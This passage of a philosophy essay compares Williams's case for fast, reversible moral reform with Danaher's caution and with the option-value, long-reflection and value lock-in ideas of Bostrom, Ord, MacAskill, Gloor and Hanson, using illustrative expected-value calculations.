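Suppose first that it is pervasive. Then the remedies are as risky as everything else. A freer marketplace of ideas might spread error if people are biased towards certain moral mistakes, while censorship might block a reform they need, and nobody knows the right balance. A society flexible enough to easily adopt whatever it takes to be moral wisdom can also rush into a new catastrophe. Danaher observes that many moral revolutionaries have seized power and led their societies into "moral desolation". People arguably wrote fixed values into constitutions to guard against this.

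If some moral knowledge is secure, Danaher expects people to cling to it and use it to judge and constrain every reform. His own candidate for such knowledge is negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. He finds it plausible and fairly easy to apply, because we know more about what makes people suffer than about what brings them joy. He doubts that it would justify the kinds of reform Williams seems to favour, and thinks the right response would be much more conservative.

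Linch partly shares the first worry. In a 2021 comment, Linch criticised Williams for stressing the speed of moral progress over its sustainability, and was at least as worried that societies would regress and do terrible new things "in the name of good" as that they would progress too slowly. Linch worried most about long-lasting mistakes, including those that might lock in bad values.

Recent events partly support these fears. According to ConstitutionNet's *A Year in Constitution-Building*, anti-democratic actors drove the overwhelming majority of the constitutional amendments that countries adopted in 2025, often to concentrate power in the executive. But making a constitution hard to amend does not reliably prevent this either. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election, but in 1937 he declared it void and replaced it.

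The second half of Danaher's dilemma seems weaker to me than the first.

Secure principles can call for radical change as well as caution. Anyone certain that suffering matters most, for example, has a strong reason to transform the way farmers raise animals. But Danaher's point does count against some of Williams's own suggestions, such as doing less to relieve the suffering of the dying.

### Keeping changes reversible

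Williams's brief answer to the charge of riskiness is that the catastrophes already under way make the risk worth running in the short run.

Williams's examples support a better reply, although he does not make it himself. He objects mainly to commitments that later people cannot undo. A society could therefore make its policies easy to change but make it hard to remove the means of reversing them, such as elections, a free press and opposition parties. This would entrench some rights, despite Williams's general suspicion of entrenchment, but those rights would protect later people's ability to correct mistakes. Chilton and Versteeg's findings suggest that rights to organise are the most promising ones to entrench.

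Norway's procedure for amending its constitution offers a model for the timing. One parliament proposes an amendment, and after a general election the next must approve it by a two-thirds majority. This gives voters time to reconsider, and later parliaments can undo most changes by the same procedure. The model is imperfect because the constitution binds later generations on some matters, forbidding amendments that contradict its principles or alter its spirit.

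Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how long mistakes last. Suppose a reform has an 80% chance of ending a wrong with a million victims a year, and a 20% chance of creating a new wrong of the same size. Waiting four years costs 3.2 million victims on average:

0.8 × 4 × 1,000,000 = 3,200,000

If the wait gives a 50% chance of stopping a bad reform that would otherwise last L years, it spares this many on average:

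0.2 × 0.5 × L × 1,000,000 = 100,000 × L

On these invented figures, waiting is worthwhile only if bad reforms would last more than 32 years. The figures therefore support Williams's call to act quickly if a society can undo its mistakes within a decade, and Danaher's advice to wait if those mistakes would be permanent.

The reconstructed reply therefore works well for taxes, bans on products and most regulations. Americans could legalise alcohol again, and a vegan society could return to raising animals. The reply works less well for payments. By 1844 almost none of the government stock that Britain had issued as compensation still belonged to the people who had received or collected it, so a later Parliament that wanted to give the money to the formerly enslaved would have had to raise it from another source.

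The reply fails when the change destroys people or institutions. Repealing a law does not revive anyone killed under it, and a society may need generations to rebuild courts or universities it has dismantled. Reformers who are certain of their cause may also begin by abolishing the elections that could remove them. A society needs strong barriers against such changes in advance, even though they might sometimes delay a reform that turns out to be right.

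## Keeping options open: Williams, Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill compared

Williams wants a society to be able to undo its mistakes. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill worry more about mistakes that nobody could undo. Like Williams, they doubt that present-day morality is right, but they worry less about a wrong already under way than about people settling the course of the whole future before they know what is valuable.

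### Who drew on whom

There is little evidence of borrowing in the works, although their ideas are similar enough to suggest it. Williams's 2015 article cites two papers by Bostrom, neither of them about keeping options open. One is a fable about ageing, which Williams cites to make the point that more people die with each year's delay in curing old age than live in Canada. The other is about dangerous knowledge. Williams refers to Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) for the theory of hedging. He also thanks the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, but doesn't say what for.

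In the other direction, MacAskill and colleagues cite a different paper by Williams, from 2013, and their bibliography omits the 2015 article. They do share its historical premise, that past generations all had grave moral blind spots, but they may well have reached it independently. (The argument about the influence of philosophers such as Locke and Mill is also theirs, and not Williams's.)

Linch says that an outline of Williams's article had slowly spread online among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. MacAskill and Ord helped found the effective altruism movement and could easily have seen the outline, but nothing in these works shows that they did.

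MacAskill and colleagues do cite Williams's *Promoting Value As Such* (2013), as work on whether moral uncertainty can justify political liberalism. This paper is closer to the theme of open options. In it, Williams argues that people can do good without first settling what is good. Some people will recognise what is valuable, pursue it for that reason and succeed, so valuable outcomes are more likely than they would otherwise be. We therefore have some reason to help others, or our own future selves, to recognise value, care about it and achieve it. The paper also anticipates the 2015 proposals for progress and flexibility.

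The argument works only if people judge value better than chance. Suppose they have to choose between a good outcome and an equally bad one, and pick the good one with probability p. The expected value of helping them succeed is then proportional to p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above one half. Danaher's fear that people are biased towards certain moral mistakes amounts to a fear that p is below one half on some questions.

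### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose humanity could take some irreversible step that has a 60% chance of being good, worth 100 units, and a 40% chance of being equally bad. Taking it now is worth 20 units on average:

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20

If people could first find out which it was, they would take the step only if it was good, and the average would rise to 60:

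0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

The option to wait is therefore worth 40 units, minus any losses from the delay. The calculation resembles the one for moral information, but it also shows that learning the answer is useless if the choice is no longer available.

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, applies this reasoning to humanity as a whole. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Bostrom thinks we may be deeply confused about what is ultimately valuable. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everybody agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked best at the time but was in fact dismal. So he sees great option value in preserving, and if possible improving, people's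 ability to recognise value and steer towards it.

Bostrom says that humanity needs much better knowledge and judgement for this, a greater ability to coordinate, more technology and resources, and values that do not become corrupted along the way. The order matters, because if a cheap and hugely destructive technology arrived before people could coordinate to control it, somebody would eventually use it. Williams makes a similar point about the order of discoveries in his remark about Genghis Khan with nuclear missiles. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. Hovering to save fuel would keep the rocket up a little longer, but it would still crash, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

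The stakes Bostrom describes are much larger than those in Williams's article. He calculates that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth if it stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. He assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their value adds up, and that it doesn't depend on when people live or whether they already exist. On those assumptions, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. He therefore proposes "maxipok", a rule of thumb that tells us to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

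Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation where MacAskill works, argues against making existential risk reduction the only priority. That would be justified if the likely futures divided sharply into very good ones and bad ones. If many lie in between, people can also substantially affect the long-term future in other ways. Bostrom's own claim was weaker than the principle Forethought rejects. He offered maxipok as an aid to setting priorities and denied that it was absolutely valid. The criticism still matters for option value. If futures vary by degrees, survival alone does not secure most of what is at stake, and the values and institutions people carry forward deserve attention too.

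### The long reflection

MacAskill proposes using those options for the long reflection, a long period in which a secure humanity works out what is valuable before it takes irreversible steps. He described it in two 2018 interviews, which MichaelA (2020) quotes at length in *Quotes about the long reflection*. Like Williams, he begins with past errors. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious, but he still defended slavery because it allowed other people to live well. MacAskill infers that we probably hold views just as bad, and that we should seek moral information and keep our options open.

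MacAskill imagines that humanity first reduces the risk of extinction to almost zero. Perhaps ten billion people, far more knowledgeable and intelligent than we are, then spend 10,000 years debating what to do with the future. They avoid committing even to a method of moral inquiry, and pursue only things that look good on almost any view, such as more empathy, knowledge, time and cooperation. They might converge on an answer. If they did not, MacAskill would become more doubtful that a correct one existed, and they might compromise by having some parts of civilisation pursue art and flourishing and others pure bliss.

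In the second interview he suggests a period of perhaps a million years. He also calls it reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He would rather have them supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences while people make the judgements, at least at first.

MacAskill defends a delay of 10,000 years by comparing it with the time a person spends choosing a career. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years is a hundred-thousandth of the total, or about 48 minutes of an 80,000-hour career. The delay would be short relative to that future, but it could still be a large burden on the hundreds of generations who would live through it.

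In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes three phases for humanity, the second of which is the long reflection. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of destroying its long-term potential is low and stays low. It then reflects, for centuries or more, and finally works to fulfil its potential. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. If that risk continued century after century, the chance of getting through 10,000 years would be (5/6)¹⁰⁰, or about one in eighty million, so it makes sense to put security first.

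Yet people need to answer some philosophical questions in order to become secure at all, as a review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out. One is how to estimate unprecedented risks. A more sceptical method might give one in a thousand where Ord gives one in six, and the answer affects how much society should spend on prevention. This supports Williams's view that intellectual progress is urgent, even for readers who accept Ord's order of events.

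### Value lock-in and the morally exploratory world

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. One of its main concerns is value lock-in, an event after which one set of values governs the future for a very long time. MacAskill fears that whoever controls advanced AI could use it to fix their values in place, because software can copy itself exactly and last indefinitely. A single culture might also dominate the world through conquest, migration or population growth, and then face no competition pushing it to change. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the main passages on lock-in in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias.

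The Corwin Amendment would have protected one bad policy in one country, and a war or a revolution could still have overturned it, whereas value lock-in would leave nobody in a position to object.

To prevent lock-in, MacAskill proposes a morally exploratory world, in which many cultures and political systems try different ways of living and people change their views through reason, reflection and empathy. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes his fallback that if some lock-in is inevitable, people should push for values that are open-minded and exploratory instead of narrow and unreflective. The book presents the long reflection as an ideal to aim for, now lasting "many centuries", which is much shorter than the periods MacAskill mentioned in 2018.

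Such a world needs rules, such as the international norms MacAskill suggests to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market. People have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". Entrenching elections and a free press involves the same paradox on a smaller scale.

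Prospect magazine published a defence of this approach, on the grounds that a society should bet on its capacity to improve rather than on any particular political or religious morality. But betting on improvement isn't morally neutral either. *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of the book, observes that openness and flexibility are controversial values and that later generations might regret them. A community that believes it already has the truth will see permanent exploration as a refusal to accept that truth. Still, openness has the advantage that people who come to regret it can abandon it, which may not be possible in a closed society.

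### Where fast reform and patience conflict

| | Williams | Bostrom | MacAskill and Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose loss is at issue | Mainly the present victims of an unrecognised wrong | Everyone who might live in the future | Everyone who might live in the future |
| Pace | End the wrong as soon as possible | Avoid permanent failure; even several million years' delay in reaching the best use of resources is "brief" | Become secure, then reflect for anything from centuries to a million years |
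| What must stay open | Laws, budgets, and the design of towns and products | The ability to recognise value and steer towards it | Civilisation's direction and its choice of values |
| What people may sacrifice | Comfort, privacy and some medical care, on the scale of a war | Some short-term welfare | Early expansion into space, and some freedom for states to outcompete each other |

The differences are partly a matter of emphasis. Williams counts a failure to build a good future among the catastrophes we may be committing, and mentions the possibility of billions of happy colonies across the stars. MacAskill hoped in 2018 that humanity would deal with poverty and other pressing problems on its way to the long reflection. The long reflection also doesn't require people to put off ordinary reforms. A country can ban cages for hens without deciding what to do with the galaxy, and can repeal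 the ban if it turns out to be wrong.

A conflict arises when both aims need the same money. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some practice is a wrong with a million victims a year. Leaving it alone for 10,000 years would cost 500 million victims in expectation:

0.05 × 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 500,000,000

On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, a rise of one in twenty million in the risk of extinction would be just as bad. Even if the practice were certainly wrong, the equivalent rise would be only one in a million. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions would therefore put safety first in almost any such conflict, even when the alternative is ending a known atrocity. This calculation shows why Crooked Timber complains that the needs and views of people alive today are a drop in the bucket on MacAskill's longtermist outlook.

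Williams could reply that his subject is wrongdoing and not only loss. Most people believe they have a stronger duty to stop wronging others than to bring about the best outcome. A slave-owner could not have justified keeping slaves by spending the profits on protecting the Earth from asteroids. The reply has a weakness, because Williams's argument for preparation depends on people behaving better later, and reducing extinction risk could also protect the people who would put things right. But it explains why someone might refuse to decide the matter by very large numbers.

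The proposals also conflict when the remedy is irreversible. If death from ageing is a catastrophe that people could end, Williams's reasoning implies that they should end it quickly. One conceivable remedy is uploading, in which a person would go on living as software. MacAskill lists uploading among the ways people could extend their values far into the future, so on his view people should be cautious about it. Nobody has proved that death from ageing is a moral catastrophe in Williams's sense, or that uploading would not threaten later generations' freedom. Williams would want people to settle both questions quickly because others are dying in the meantime, while MacAskill would want them to take as long as they need.

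For ordinary reforms, it makes sense to act quickly where people can undo the change and wait where they can't, and this is a sensible compromise here too. The essay on Williams at Bentham's Newsletter supports waiting where people can't undo the change. It argues that the world should have reflected before anyone built the first factory farm, and should reflect now before creating vast numbers of digital minds that may have interests, or letting a few powerful people decide how to use the resources of space. If people had reflected before building factory farms, half a million meat-processing workers might not have to retrain today.

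The example also shows a weakness in the compromise. The first factory farm would not have looked irreversible, and it was legally reversible. Factory farming became hard to undo as jobs, prices and diets came to depend on it. People would have to judge whether a practice is likely to become entrenched, which is harder than checking whether they could legally end it.

### Whether anyone would use the options

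Lukas Gloor, a researcher concerned with preventing future suffering, thinks many people overrate option value. MichaelA quotes Gloor's account of the argument he rejects. According to that argument, people who are unsure whether the future will be good should still prioritize preventing extinction, because their descendants will know more and can decide not to settle space if doing so would cause too much suffering.

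Gloor replies that this helps least where people need it most. Thoughtful and compassionate people will probably avoid the worst outcomes if they end up in control, but he expects most future suffering to come from cases in which events pass a point of no return and such people never gain control. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* similarly argues that those living in a dystopia are unlikely to have the ability or the motivation to reflect carefully.

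The earlier example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is only a 30% chance that the people in charge will find out whether the irreversible step is good and act on the answer, and that otherwise somebody takes the step regardless. Waiting is then worth 32 units instead of 60:

0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32

Acting at once was worth 20 units, so the option value has fallen from 40 units to 12. Even 12 may be too high, because people who ignore evidence could do worse than we would by acting on our best guess today.

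Gloor accepts that a reflective society would still have some risks of suffering to reduce, and that new knowledge could change how people see those risks. He thinks option value makes preventing extinction more important, but not by enough to make it the top priority for people who give only a little credence to views that prize very good futures.

His objection is stronger against a policy of surviving first and leaving ethics to later generations than against Bostrom's full proposal, which requires sound judgement and uncorrupted values as well as survival. It also applies to Williams, because wealth and easily amended laws are options that people can use badly, as Parliament's payment to slave-owners shows.

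### Who would keep the peace during a long reflection

Hanson called the long reflection "spectacularly bad" in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) doubted that humanity could eliminate the gravest risks without first making the decisions that reflection was meant to inform. For example, Bostrom suggests that global surveillance or restrictions on information might be necessary to keep destructive technology out of dangerous hands, but how much liberty people should give up for safety is a moral question. The EA Forum's entry on the long reflection therefore suggests that it may be a mistake to divide the future into a stage of safety followed by a stage of reflection.

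This seems right about strict stages, though people could still make the necessary decisions provisionally and leave the most permanent ones until last.

Stocker also questions whether people could keep up the reflection for 10,000 years without harming themselves or the environment, and whether moral philosophy can flourish in something like a vacuum. Williams's dolphin example suggests that it can't, because people find out what their principles require by dealing with practical matters such as fishing nets and food supplies. A morally exploratory world would meet this objection better than 10,000 years of reflection, since its people would keep living under different institutions and seeing the results.

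In his 2022 review, Hanson argues that someone would have to restrain countries and companies that preferred to press ahead. His main worry is that any body strong enough to do that for centuries could impose its own values instead. He thinks that competition might eventually make values converge, but that central control would do it much faster. He also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past.

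The length of the reflection matters a great deal. If such a body had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of falling into the hands of people who would lock in their own values, the chance of that happening would be about 5% over 500 years and about 63% over 10,000 years. The yearly figure is invented, but at any constant yearly risk, a reflection lasting centuries would be safer in this respect than one lasting millennia.

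In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an EA Forum discussion, one commenter attributes the dispute to a difference in values. The commenter argues that Hanson does not particularly want the future to go well by present human standards, so he has little to gain from a process designed to achieve that. This may explain why he dismisses the idea so firmly, but it doesn't answer his worry about power, which should trouble anyone who does care about those standards. MacAskill's suggestion that people limit the dominance of any single country partly answers this worry, but to work, the limits would have to apply equally to the authority that enforced them.
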